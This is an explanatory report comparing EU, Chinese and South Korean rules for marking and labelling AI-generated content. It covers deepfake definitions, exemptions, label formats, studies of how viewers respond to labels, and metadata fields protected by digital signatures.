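The European Commission derives further exclusions from the purpose of Article 50(2), which is to help people tell AI content from other content. If people will never see the output, or are not meant to interpret it or act on it, a mark does little for that purpose. The exclusions are:

- short outputs, such as single words, image captions and the labels on buttons;
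- source code, including comments that are an integral part of it;
- messages that pass only between machines;
- intermediate material in closed production workflows, for instance in film, games or advertising, although the final output needs a mark.

The article also doesn't cover playlists and rankings of existing content, because the system creates nothing new. Plain recordings by sensors are excluded too. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission significantly expanded the exclusions between the draft and final Guidelines, and they now explicitly include translations and source code.

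Excluding source code makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, since few people mistake a program for evidence of a real event. However, people reading AI-written software then have no right to a mark showing where the code came from. The exclusion for short outputs is separate from the EU Code's length limit for watermarks in text.

Some industrial and business-to-business systems need no marking, but only if they meet three conditions. The output must be strictly technical, such as engineering designs or maintenance instructions. It must be intended only for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations. It must also not be intended for or usable by people outside the company, which needs safeguards, such as access controls, against foreseeable misuse. A factory that generates repair instructions for its own technicians could qualify,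 but it would have to mark the same instructions if it planned to send them to customers.

Real-time content in a video game or virtual reality may also be exempt if nobody records or shares it, marking it is technically infeasible, and the people who see it know that AI made it.

### The EU's definition of a deepfake

Under the EU AI Act, deployers must label images, audio and video only if they are deepfakes, while providers must mark output whether or not it is realistic. Article 3(60) defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission divides this definition into four elements, all of which must be present.

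Resemblance requires a high level of similarity, though the content need not be identical to its subject. The deployer has to compare the two objectively, paying attention to distinctive features. If the flooded-station clip shows the station's clock tower and entrance hall, it is probably similar enough, even if the platforms are in the wrong order.

The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, although the word seems to limit the definition to real subjects. A photorealistic portrait of an invented person therefore qualifies, as would a realistic depiction of a flood at an invented station. The definition excludes only subjects that are plainly impossible and cannot mislead anyone, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* reports that technology companies had hoped for a narrower concept in the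 final Guidelines. They may still be able to argue for one in court, because the Guidelines are not binding and "could plausibly exist" stretches the meaning of "existing".

The range of possible subjects is also broad. "Persons" includes realistic avatars, "entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" covers realistic scenes of any kind. It is hard to think of a realistic picture without at least one of these. Text does not count as a deepfake, even if it is a convincing forgery.

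Whether content is covered therefore depends mostly on the last element, false appearance. Content can be inauthentic even if its message is true. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. The results may be correct and the executive may have approved every word, but the executive never gave the speech.

The assessment is objective. It depends on how the content would appear in context to its foreseeable audience, including children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead. Whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone doesn't matter, so a business could not defend the station clip as a prank. The deployer does not have to consider every other audience that third parties might show the content to. For example, a video on a subscribers-only page does not automatically count as public.

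Realistic content can also fall outside the definition because of its context. Film audiences expect special effects and artificial backgrounds, so these are unlikely to count, but a wholly AI-generated actor or a younger version of a real one probably does. Replacing the background of a product photograph for aesthetic reasons may be harmless, while substantially changing the background of a news photograph may affect what readers believe happened.

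This makes the EU definition more flexible than a test of realism alone, but also less predictable. Two companies could publish the same image on different websites and reach different conclusions about whether the definition covers it.

### Creative works in the EU

Article 50(4) has a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This rule applies, for example, to a film with a digital copy of a dead actor.

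The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly, requiring that the audience be able to recognise the nature of the work from its style, its setting or their own expectations. A comic picture of a politician qualifies if it is clearly meant to criticise that politician's decisions, but realistic AI-made scenes of the Holocaust on social media do not. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) explains that if content is both creative and informative, the informative character prevails and the standard rule applies. A documentary with an AI-made historical scene may therefore need a standard label, although a feature film with the same scene would not.

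The Commission accepts that an advertisement can qualify for the exception as evidently creative in specific situations, but its examples of content that does not qualify include a synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product and a teleshopping video with simulated customers. Reed Smith concludes that advertisers have very little scope to use lighter labels.

### Public-interest text and editorial control

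Of the three, only the EU has a separate labelling duty for text on matters of public interest. A deployer that publishes text to inform the public on such a matter must disclose if the text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated.

"Published" means available to a fairly large and open-ended group of readers, even behind a paywall. Internal company messages and private letters do not count. The subjects covered include politics, health, consumer safety, the environment, and economic or cultural developments open to public debate. A weather institute's storm warning and a listed company's report to investors both qualify. Fantasy novels and most product descriptions are not covered, but a description that makes claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability may be. The duty also does not apply to a news summary that a chatbot gives only to the person who asked for it.

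Publishers can omit the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge or authority to review the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. Spell-checking is not enough, and neither is a review by another AI system followed by a quick human approval. The publisher should also make it easy to find the name or function of whoever is responsible, along with contact details.

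The exception ends if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A newspaper that lets software rewrite approved articles for different readers would have to send the new versions back to an editor or label them. Paul, Weiss adds that companies that sign the EU Code need documented workflows, because simply asserting that a review took place is not enough.

This exception probably removes most of the duty for well-run newsrooms. It has a reasonable basis, because readers can hold a responsible publisher to account for errors whether a person or a machine made them. But readers who want to know whether AI wrote an article will often not find out.

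### Content from before August 2026

The EU's exemption for older content covers any deepfake made before 2 August 2026, even if a deployer publishes it later. For public-interest text, the exemption depends on the publication date. If a company generated such a report with AI in July 2026 but first published it in September, the report needed a label unless it had gone through editorial review. The European Commission encourages companies to label older deepfakes too, but doesn't expect them to audit their archives or change product packaging they have already printed.

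The deepfake rule is lenient toward archived content but difficult to check, because a viewer cannot usually tell whether a video dates from July or August 2026, and a deployer might have an incentive to claim the earlier date. China's duty to declare AI content applies when a person posts it, and Article 10 makes no exception for older files.

### South Korea: generated output and realistic output

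Article 31(2) of the Korean AI Basic Act covers the output of generative AI. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* gives the definition of generative AI as an AI system that produces text, sound, images, video and other output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. As in China, the output does not need to look real to be covered. Article 31(1) separately requires advance notice that a product uses AI, whatever the product generates.

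Article 31(3) adds a stricter duty for sound, images, video and similar output that is difficult to distinguish from reality. Korean law does not require the content to resemble an existing subject or to falsely appear authentic, so an invented face would qualify if it looked real enough. The Commission's broad reading of "existing" brings the EU close to the same result, but the EU definition still allows for context, such as a film audience that expects artificial scenery.

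Korea's artistic exception resembles the EU's. Shin & Kim explain that, for artistic or creative works, the operator may give the notice in a way that does not interfere with the exhibition or enjoyment of the work. The Korean provision lacks the word "evidently" and does not give priority to a work's informative character, so an inventive advertisement might qualify more easily in Korea than in the EU.

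The exemptions are in the Enforcement Decree and the ministry's guidelines rather than in Article 31. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, listed three in its comments on the draft Decree: cases where the use of AI is already obvious, systems used only for internal business, and other cases that the minister defines. The Korean law firm BKL includes the first two in its summary of the transparency guidelines.

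The exemption for obvious use should be read narrowly. People who type a request into an image generator always know that AI made the result, so if their knowledge were enough to trigger the exemption, it would remove most of the labelling duty. In its guidelines, the ministry still expects a label or mark on files that leave the app, which supports the narrow reading.

Korea's exemption for internal use seems wider than the EU's. A company chatbot that drafts staff announcements would probably be exempt in Korea if no one outside the company uses it. In the EU, the announcements would need a mark because they are not strictly technical.

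Korea is stricter than the EU on source code. Under the guidelines, providers of coding tools should disclose AI use, for example in the project description or in code comments. CCIA and BKL also do not list minor editing among Korea's exemptions, so an AI filter that brightens a photograph could fall under Article 31(2) if it counts as generative AI, unless its use of AI is obvious.

### Five items under the three laws

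The table applies these rules to five items, all made after August 2026 with generative AI services available in all three jurisdictions. It shows whether each jurisdiction's law covers the content, regardless of who must comply.

| Item | China | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake clip of a politician giving a speech | Mark and visible label | Mark; label as a deepfake | Articles 31(2) and 31(3) |
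| Advertisement with a photographed car on an AI-generated mountain road | Mark; visible label if the scene might mislead the public | Mark; no label unless the picture misleads people about the car | Article 31(2); probably Article 31(3) if the road looks real |
| News article that AI drafted and a responsible editor checked and revised | Mark; visible label if the draft might mislead the public | Mark on the AI draft; no label | Article 31(2) only |
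| Unchecked machine translation of a news article | Probably a mark; visible label uncertain | No mark; probably a label | Article 31(2), unless the use of AI is obvious |
| Actor made younger in a feature film | Mark and visible label | Mark; lighter disclosure as a deepfake | Articles 31(2) and 31(3), with the artistic exception |

All three laws cover the clip of the politician because it shows a recognisable person doing something that never happened, which meets even the narrowest of their tests. If the clip were satire, the EU and Korea would allow a less intrusive disclosure, provided it met the conditions of their creative exceptions. The Chinese rules make no distinction between satire and other content.

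In Korea, the AI-generated mountain road in the car advertisement needs a label under Article 31(3) because it is hard to tell from a real one. In the EU, the deployer has to consider what the audience would wrongly believe. The European Commission discusses almost the same example and finds no deepfake as long as the advertisement does not mislead people about the car and its use. If the generator also made the car look better than it is, the EU would require a label too. China's condition about misleading the public could be read as requiring a label for the road or as not requiring one.

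The rules differ on the news article because only the EU drops the label requirement when an editor has checked the facts. Writing assistants are on China's list, so the visible label there depends on whether the text might mislead the public. In Korea, the article falls outside the stricter rule because it is text, whether or not an editor has checked it.

The Commission exempts machine translations from the marking duty in Article 50(2) because they do not change the meaning, but this exemption does not extend to the labelling duty in Article 50(4). The Commission's examples of text that qualifies for the editorial exception include a translated article that a person has reviewed, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest may need a label. Such a translation could therefore need a label for readers but no machine-readable mark, the reverse of the usual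 position in the EU. Neither China's Measures nor the Korean exemptions mention translation. In Korea, a service that calls itself an AI translator could argue that its use of AI is obvious.

All three laws cover the younger actor, but they treat the finished film differently. The EU requires a disclosure that does not interfere with the viewer's enjoyment. Korea allows the same kind of disclosure, but the duty falls on the company that supplies the effect, not the film producer, so the audience may never see one. China has no artistic exception, although Article 9 lets the studio request a copy without the visible label. Under Article 10, whoever then posts the film on an online platform must declare the AI content. Article 10 applies only to publication through online services, so it does not cover cinema screenings.

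## Visible labels and notices

A visible label that is lawful in one of the three jurisdictions can be too small, too brief or wrongly worded for another. China specifies label size as a percentage and duration in seconds. In Korea, the form of the label depends mainly on whether the content stays inside the service that generated it. EU law requires only that people get the information clearly and in time, and the voluntary EU Code provides the details.

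### China: exact wording, size and duration

The Labelling Standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), prescribes a label for each type of content. The wording must combine "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. Typical labels in the Standard's examples are "AI生成" and "人工智能生成合成". Only text can instead carry a small corner mark, for which "AI" is enough.

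| Content | Form of the label | Position | Size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or a corner mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | No figure; legible font and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Characters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken words or a rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Speech at normal speed, about 120 to 160 characters a minute |
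| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames; optionally again later | At least 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds at normal playback speed |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening view; optionally again during use | At least 5% of the shortest side |
| Chatbot or other interface | Words | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | On display continuously |

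On a square picture 1,000 pixels wide, the characters must be at least 50 pixels high, so they are hard to overlook. The rule does not cover contrast. The Standard requires a legible font and colour for text and interfaces, but mentions only the font for images and video. White characters on a pale sky would still have to be clearly perceptible to users, because the general definition of a visible label requires it.

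The rhythm for audio is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few listeners are likely to recognise it, and the Standard does not require anyone to explain it. A spoken label is clearer, and at the prescribed speed the six characters of 人工智能生成 take only two to three seconds.

Labels on text and audio may come at the end, so a listener could hear a whole synthetic interview before learning that it is synthetic. The Korean guidelines and the EU Code both put the spoken notice at the beginning. For voice assistants, automated customer service and navigation, the Standard treats the start or end of each exchange as the start or end of the audio, so an assistant that relies on spoken labels has to repeat them with every answer.

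On a literal reading of the wording rule, the English label "AI-generated" does not comply because it contains neither the Chinese term for "generated" nor the one for "synthesised". A foreign company that already labels its videos in English would need a bilingual label or a separate version for China.

### South Korea: on the screen or in the file

While a picture stays inside an app, the company can put the notice on the picture or on the surrounding screen. If users can download or share the picture, a notice on the screen is no longer enough, and the company must label the file itself. Shin & Kim list the methods that the ministry's guidelines accept inside a service:

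- A chatbot provider can give a notice at the start, keep a logo in the chat window, or state on the screen that an AI model is generating the data in real time. If there is no room for text, a tooltip (a note that appears when the user points at something) is enough.
- The provider of a voice assistant gives a spoken or written notice before use. On a physical product, such as a voice-controlled appliance, the notice goes on the exterior. If the user starts each exchange, the provider doesn't have to repeat the notice.
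- A game company identifies AI characters by their names or in their first lines of dialogue. It also tells players, for example when they log in, that the voices are AI-generated.
- The provider of a writing assistant or similar tool shows a logo in the interface and gives a notice before use. It does not have to label each output.

For exported files, the company can usually choose between a label people can see or hear and a machine-readable mark. The label can be a logo in a picture, a notice at the start of a video, a spoken statement at the start of a recording, or a line in a document's header or on a presentation's first slide. A company that uses only the machine-readable mark must notify the user at least once, in text or sound, when the user downloads the file.

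People who see the file later may therefore get no notice, whereas in China downloaded files keep their visible label by default.

For realistic output under Article 31(3), the Korean guidelines do not accept a machine-readable mark alone. A realistic video must show that it is AI-generated throughout playback, for instance with a permanent logo. Realistic audio needs only a brief statement at the start, so a clip from the middle of a cloned voice recording would carry no notice, whereas a clip from a labelled video would still show the logo. This difference is hard to justify by risk, because a fake telephone message can deceive people as easily as a fake video. The reason may be practical, since a continuous announcement would make speech difficult to follow.

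Artistic and creative works are exempt from the rule on full playback. For these works, the company can show the notice at a different time from the main content or in a form viewers do not see. For all realistic output, the company must also consider the age, physical abilities and social circumstances of its main users, so a written logo would be a poor choice in an app for children too young to read.

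### The EU: noticeable at first exposure

Article 50(5) of the EU AI Act sets the binding minimum. People must receive the information in a "clear and distinguishable manner" no later than their first interaction with the system or exposure to the content, and the information must meet applicable accessibility requirements. The article does not specify wording, size or duration. Deployers who sign the EU Code, which the European Commission published, accept more detailed rules.

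The main element of a signatory's visible label is "AI" in capital letters of equal height. The English acronym is the default, and signatories may use the national one only if a national language law rules out English. They can choose the size, colour and typeface, as long as people can read and recognise the label. The Code encourages but does not require them to state whether AI generated or only modified the content, and what it changed.

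Viewers must be able to recognise the label at once, without clicking or paying sustained attention. The deployer embeds it in the content or uses an overlay that appears to be part of the content. The label must be where nothing else covers it, such as the top right corner. The Chinese Standard's examples put the label at the bottom right, where many video apps display captions and buttons.

The Code's rules for video cover cases where people start watching late or share only a fragment. Signatories show the label at the beginning, at regular intervals where possible, and in any case after interruptions such as advertising breaks. The Code sets no maximum interval. It encourages signatories to keep the label on screen for the whole deepfake or, in a longer programme, for the part that contains it.

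An audio deepfake starts with a short disclaimer in plain language, in English or the language of the recording. Long recordings and live audio need reminders at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions. If there is a screen, for example in a car, the deployer also displays a visual label. Signatories may replace the spoken disclaimer with a short sound signal, called an earcon, but only if they also teach the public what it means. A company that used China's Morse rhythm in Europe would therefore have to run an information campaign or repeat an explanation.

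For published text, the label goes where readers will see it first, such as above the text or near the headline. A deployer may label only the part that AI wrote. For very short texts, the deployer can use a notice in the interface instead.

The Code also lets companies that use a deepfake only internally, such as in a staff training video, put the notice in the room or on the screen from which employees open the video, as long as employees see the notice first. For art, satire and fiction, signatories can put the label in the credits, beside the video, or in a programme note. Cinemas and galleries can provide the information at the entrance or on the ticket.

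The Code says much more about accessibility than the Chinese Standard does. Signatories have to consider screen readers, high contrast and viewers with impaired colour vision. For people with hearing impairments, the Code suggests that a device could vibrate before it plays an audio deepfake.

### The EU icons and how people responded to them

The Code's annex contains three free, optional icons. The basic icon has only the letters "AI", and the other two add the word "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". The European Commission explained in March 2026 that the second draft contained only examples of a possible icon for discussion in workshops.

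According to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, the EU's "generated" icon is for content that AI created entirely, without human editorial control. The "modified" icon is for existing human-made content altered with AI. Each icon comes in black, white and two half-transparent versions. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, also offers the icons in Slovene.

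CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* notes that using an icon does not in itself prove compliance. A deployer who places the icon where a caption covers it has not given people the information clearly. A company can also comply by using its own label instead of the official icons.

Before the final version, researchers tested several designs on people in a number of member states. They examined whether participants noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icons, and how authentic the content seemed to them. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a written word such as "modified" did significantly better on both noticeability and clarity. Participants said the word made it clearer what AI had done. According to the annex, the findings and method will be published, but it gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers cannot tell from it how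 large the advantage was.

The Code only encourages signatories to add a word to the basic icon, so they can comply with the icon alone, even though the version with a word performed better in the European tests. China requires a second term, which makes its label closer to that version.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, warns that a generic "AI-generated" label can mislead people about how content was made. It recommends labels that show the degree of AI involvement. The "modified" icon partly does this, but it covers both a changed face and a changed background. A task force under the Code is to explore an interactive layer with further details and develop an audio version of the icon.

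### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Separately from labels on content, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI (*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026, from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC). No notice is needed if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person in the circumstances. Certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

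Korea's Article 31(1) requires advance notice that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI, whether or not users converse with it. An image editor with a generative function therefore needs the notice. Shin & Kim report that a company can put the notice in its terms of service or contract, on the screen, or, for a service at a physical location, on a sign there. Few people read terms of service, so a company could give valid notice that many users never see. A sentence deep in a contract would probably not satisfy the EU's requirement of clarity.

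In China, the continuous text in a chatbot's interface both labels the answers as AI-generated and reminds users that a machine is writing them. The Labelling Standard has no general exception for cases where this is obvious, though the duty depends on whether the service might mislead the public. China has drawn up separate rules for AI companions and other human-like services. The December 2025 draft required providers to remind users prominently that they were interacting with AI, not a person.

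The three approaches differ when an AI agent calls a restaurant to book a table. In the EU, the restaurant employee is the person interacting with the system, so the provider must ensure that the employee learns at the start of the call that the caller is an AI, unless this is obvious. The Korean notice goes to the "user", who here is probably the customer who sent the agent and already knows. The employee may still hear a label on the synthetic voice under Article 31(3). Under the Chinese Standard, a provider that labels the voice itself could put the spoken label at the end of the call, after the employee has taken the booking.

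### Labelling a 30-second video

Suppose a business publishes the flooded-station clip in all three jurisdictions. The clip is realistic, lasts 30 seconds, measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and is not evidently a work of art or satire. The table shows what viewers must see in each jurisdiction, regardless of which company is responsible for the label.

| | China | South Korea | EU, following the EU Code |
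|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "AI" or 人工智能, with 生成 and/or 合成 | No fixed wording, but users must clearly recognise that AI made the clip | "AI" in capitals; "generated" encouraged |
| Position | Edge or corner | On part of the screen | Where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner |
| Minimum height | 54 pixels | No figure | No figure, but readable |
| Time on screen | At least 2 seconds, from the opening frames | All 30 seconds | At the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals |

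The Chinese figure of 54 pixels is 5% of the clip's shorter side, which is 1,080 pixels, so it would be the same if the clip were vertical. The label can disappear after the first two seconds of the 30-second clip. A screenshot from the middle would then show a flooded station with no visible sign that AI made the clip.

Every screenshot of the Korean version would include the logo unless someone cropped it out. The logo could be much smaller than the Chinese text, as long as users clearly recognised it. In the EU, the label must appear from the start. Leaving it on throughout such a short clip is easier than deciding what counts as a regular interval, and it follows the Code's recommendation.

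One label could probably satisfy all three sets of rules. It would show a prominent "AI" with 生成 and "generated" beside it, at least 54 pixels high, in the top right corner for the full 30 seconds. The size and the Chinese characters would meet China's rules, and the duration would meet Korea's. The company might add a Korean word to make the label clearer to Korean users. Many companies would rather produce separate versions than put such a large label on every copy.

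### Experiments on noticing and believing labels

The legal rules rely on people noticing labels and drawing sensible conclusions from them. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs had a credit, and some AI images had a label. Participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from, and their interest in the outlet's newsletter changed little on average. Poor recall does not prove that they missed the labels, because people may notice a label and forget it within minutes. But it is a reason for caution about the high noticeability found in the EU's icon tests, where participants may have paid more attention to the icons than they would while reading the news.

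In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether a label makes people doubt a fake and whether the absence of a label makes them trust other content. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts each, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. A control group saw no labels. For the other participants, three of the six AI images carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for another. Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

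The "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. The "Misleading" label had almost the same effect (0.28 standard deviations). Participants seem to have treated both labels as a general warning, even though "AI-generated" describes only how the image was made.

Participants who saw labels on some images also rated the unlabelled ones 0.019 higher, about a fifth of the direct effect. This increase was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for AI images (0.011). The difference between the two was not significant either, and the study was too small to determine whether unlabelled AI images gain credibility. The increase for real photographs was harmless in this experiment because they all showed real events.

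Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people, about half from the EU and half from the United States, for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Participants judged 24 simulated posts that combined real or AI-generated images with true or false claims, including real photographs with false captions. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all AI images, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The label read "AI-Generated" and was in the top right corner, much as the EU Code suggests.

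Labels slightly increased how often participants rejected false claims with AI images, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants in the groups with labels also became less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, their ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing.

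These results suggest that many people take an "AI-generated" label to mean that content is false, and a missing label to mean that it is true. The EU Code states that the label concerns a picture's origin, not its trustworthiness, but the participants did not make this distinction. None of the three laws requires an AI label on an old photograph of a real flood reposted as today's news. Such a photograph could become more convincing on a platform where viewers expect a label on anything suspicious.

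The experiment gives less direct evidence about AI fakes that lack a label. Participants did worse on false claims with AI images when labels were faulty than when they were correct, but the obvious explanation is that some of the fakes had no warning. The researchers did not separately show that an unlabelled fake is more believable among labelled images than on a platform without labels. The possibility matters because many fakes are unlabelled. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four platforms, found a platform's own label on only a third of the deepfakes that experts had identified.

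Both studies measured single sessions and instructed participants to judge the posts. People scrolling through a feed may give a label less attention or rely on it more as a shortcut. Repeated exposure could also change what they think it means. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms explain that a label indicates AI origin, not misinformation, but they did not test whether such an explanation would remove the side effects.

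People still want labels. Of the survey participants who saw labels, 75.7% wanted them on real platforms and 13.5% did not. But they had less confidence in the system, and even a correct system can easily appear faulty. In the group where every label was correct, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 48.9% thought some real photographs had been wrongly labelled. The questions may have prompted these answers.

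### Effects on text, persuasion and sharing

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a sample designed to represent UK adults saw the same article, half with an AI label and half without. The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy but had only limited other effects. A publisher with an accurate AI-written article therefore has a reason to use the EU's editorial exception and avoid the label.

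Political arguments appear to be even less sensitive to labels. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The messages shifted participants' views by almost 10 percentage points and were equally persuasive whether the label attributed them to AI or to a human expert, even though most participants believed the label. This is not very surprising, since an argument can be sound regardless of who wrote it, while a picture of a flood is evidence only if the flood took place.

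The evidence on how labels affect sharing and engagement is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Yang in which labels on text had no significant effect on willingness to share it, and another by Gamage and colleagues in which labels did not change engagement with posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite newer studies in which engagement with labelled content fell. If that happens on real platforms, creators who label their work honestly could lose part of their audience to those who do not.

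## Information stored in the file's metadata

An image file's metadata can hold a record of the image's origin that viewers don't see. China specifies each field of this record. The EU Code leaves most of the fields open but requires a digital signature, and South Korea accepts metadata as one of several options. The record is useful only while it stays in the file, and many ordinary operations remove it.

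### How software writes and reads metadata

A JPEG file consists of segments. Some hold the compressed picture, and others hold metadata such as the camera model. When a generator saves the station picture, it writes its record into a metadata segment. An image viewer draws only the picture, so the record changes nothing on the screen. A program that checks for the record searches the segments for the right one and reads the text inside.

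To find the record, a program must search in the right place and for the right format. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, chose XMP (Extensible Metadata Platform), a common format for images, for the Chinese record. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes the committee's guide for image files, dated 28 August 2025, four days before the duty took effect. The record goes into a segment named APP1 in a JPEG file and a text block named iTXt in a PNG file. The guide also describes alternatives outside XMP, such as the user comment field that cameras and phones can write, so a program that searches only the XMP data could miss a record that follows the guide.

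### The Chinese entry, field by field

Appendix E of the Labelling Standard, issued by the Standardization Administration of China, requires a metadata entry with seven fields and a name containing "AIGC" (AI-generated content).

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | "1" if the content is AI-generated, "2" if it may be, "3" if someone suspects that it is |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company that runs the generation service |
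| ProduceID | Unique number that this company gives the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the same company |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes the content |
| PropagateID | Unique number that the platform gives the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

The three label values correspond to the three situations in Article 6 of the Labelling Measures, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. A platform uses "1" if the file's metadata already identifies the picture as AI-generated, "2" if only the user says it is, and "3" if neither does but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI. A generator always writes "1" because its output is known to be AI-generated.

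For the station picture, an invented company's app might write this entry:

```
{"AIGC":{
  "Label":"1",
  "ContentProducer":"001191110000EXAMPLE00110001",
  "ProduceID":"A7F3-000417",
  "ReservedCode1":"",
  "ContentPropagator":"001191110000EXAMPLE00110001",
  "PropagateID":"A7F3-000417",
  "ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The producer and platform fields match because, under the Standard, the generator initially fills in both pairs with its own details. When someone uploads the picture, the platform enters its own code under ContentPropagator and its own number under PropagateID. The file may contain only one such entry, so if a user then downloads the picture and posts it on another platform, the second platform presumably overwrites the first platform's details. The entry therefore records the picture's source and latest distributor, but not any platforms in between.

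The Standard also restricts the values mainly to basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, without spaces, so a company with a Chinese name has a reason to enter a code instead of the name. There is no field for the date.

### Which fields identify a company or a person

ContentProducer and ContentPropagator identify companies. Regulators released rules for the company codes together with the Standard, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a guide for the Chinese cloud company's customers, explains the 27 characters:

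- Characters 1 and 2 give the version of the coding rules, currently "00".
- Character 3 is "1" for an organisation or "2" for an individual.
- Character 4 is "1" if the code uses the organisation's official registration number.
- Characters 5 to 22 are that registration number.
- Character 23 is "1" for a generation service or "2" for distribution.
- Characters 24 to 27 number the particular service or model.

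Anyone who can read the file can therefore look up the company. No field identifies the person who asked for the picture, unless an individual runs the service and uses a personal code. But the company can link each ProduceID to a user account in its own records, and Alibaba Cloud describes the number as a way to trace content. PropagateID could similarly lead to the account that posted the picture.

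An account in China can usually be traced to a real person, because the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* forbid providers to offer publication services to users who have not verified their identity, for example with a mobile phone or identity card number. A member of the public who reads the metadata entry learns only which companies handled the picture. An authority with access to those companies' records could probably find out who made it and who posted it, as long as the companies still have the records. The six-month minimum retention period in the Labelling Measures applies only to logs about copies supplied without a visible label.

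The two numbers identify a piece of content only when combined with the company fields. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* points out that no globally recognised system exists for numbering individual pieces of content. Two companies could therefore give the same ProduceID to different pictures.

### How a digital signature reveals tampering

Anyone with a free metadata editor can replace the company code in an unprotected entry with a competitor's, or copy the whole entry into a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated. Providers who sign the EU Code must therefore digitally sign any metadata they record about AI generation, and time-stamp it if their system has access to the time.

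The signature depends on a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single pixel of the station picture produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash as the original.

1. The generator computes the hash of the picture and puts it in the record, next to the statement that AI made the picture.
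2. The company signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only it should have.
3. The generator stores the record, the signature and a certificate in the file. The certificate links the company to a public key, which anyone may use to check its signatures.
4. A reader's software computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature with the public key.

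If someone repaints the water, the hashes no longer match. If they also replace the hash in the record, the signature no longer matches the record, and they cannot make a new signature in the company's name without its private key. FADGI, a US government initiative on digitisation, adds in a draft glossary that the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed.

A signature does not stop anyone from deleting the record, which leaves the picture looking like any other file without metadata. It also doesn't help if the private key leaks, because whoever has the key can sign false records. The EU Code requires signatories to keep their keys confidential but makes an exception where the setting does not allow it, such as when a generator runs on a user's own computer. A skilled user might extract the key from such a program, so its signatures deserve less trust.

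The time stamp could help show whether a deepfake qualifies for the EU's exemption for those made before 2 August 2026. A reliable stamp from July would support a deployer's claim to the exemption. For older files without a stamp, the authorities would have to rely on other evidence.

China relies on the two reserved fields to protect the metadata, but companies may leave them unused. The Standard's example of a "digital signature" for the first field is only 40 characters long, the length of a hash from the outdated SHA-1 method. A plain hash is weaker than a signature because anyone who changes the data can compute a new hash. Alibaba Cloud suggests a hash based on the company code and the content number. Neither describes the picture, so a forger could copy the complete entry into another picture and it would still pass the check. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on cybersecurity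 protection for AI-generated synthetic content identification metadata* describes an August 2025 guide with methods for signing the entry and binding it cryptographically. Companies that follow the guide can make their entries much harder to forge, but the Standard still permits entries with no protection.

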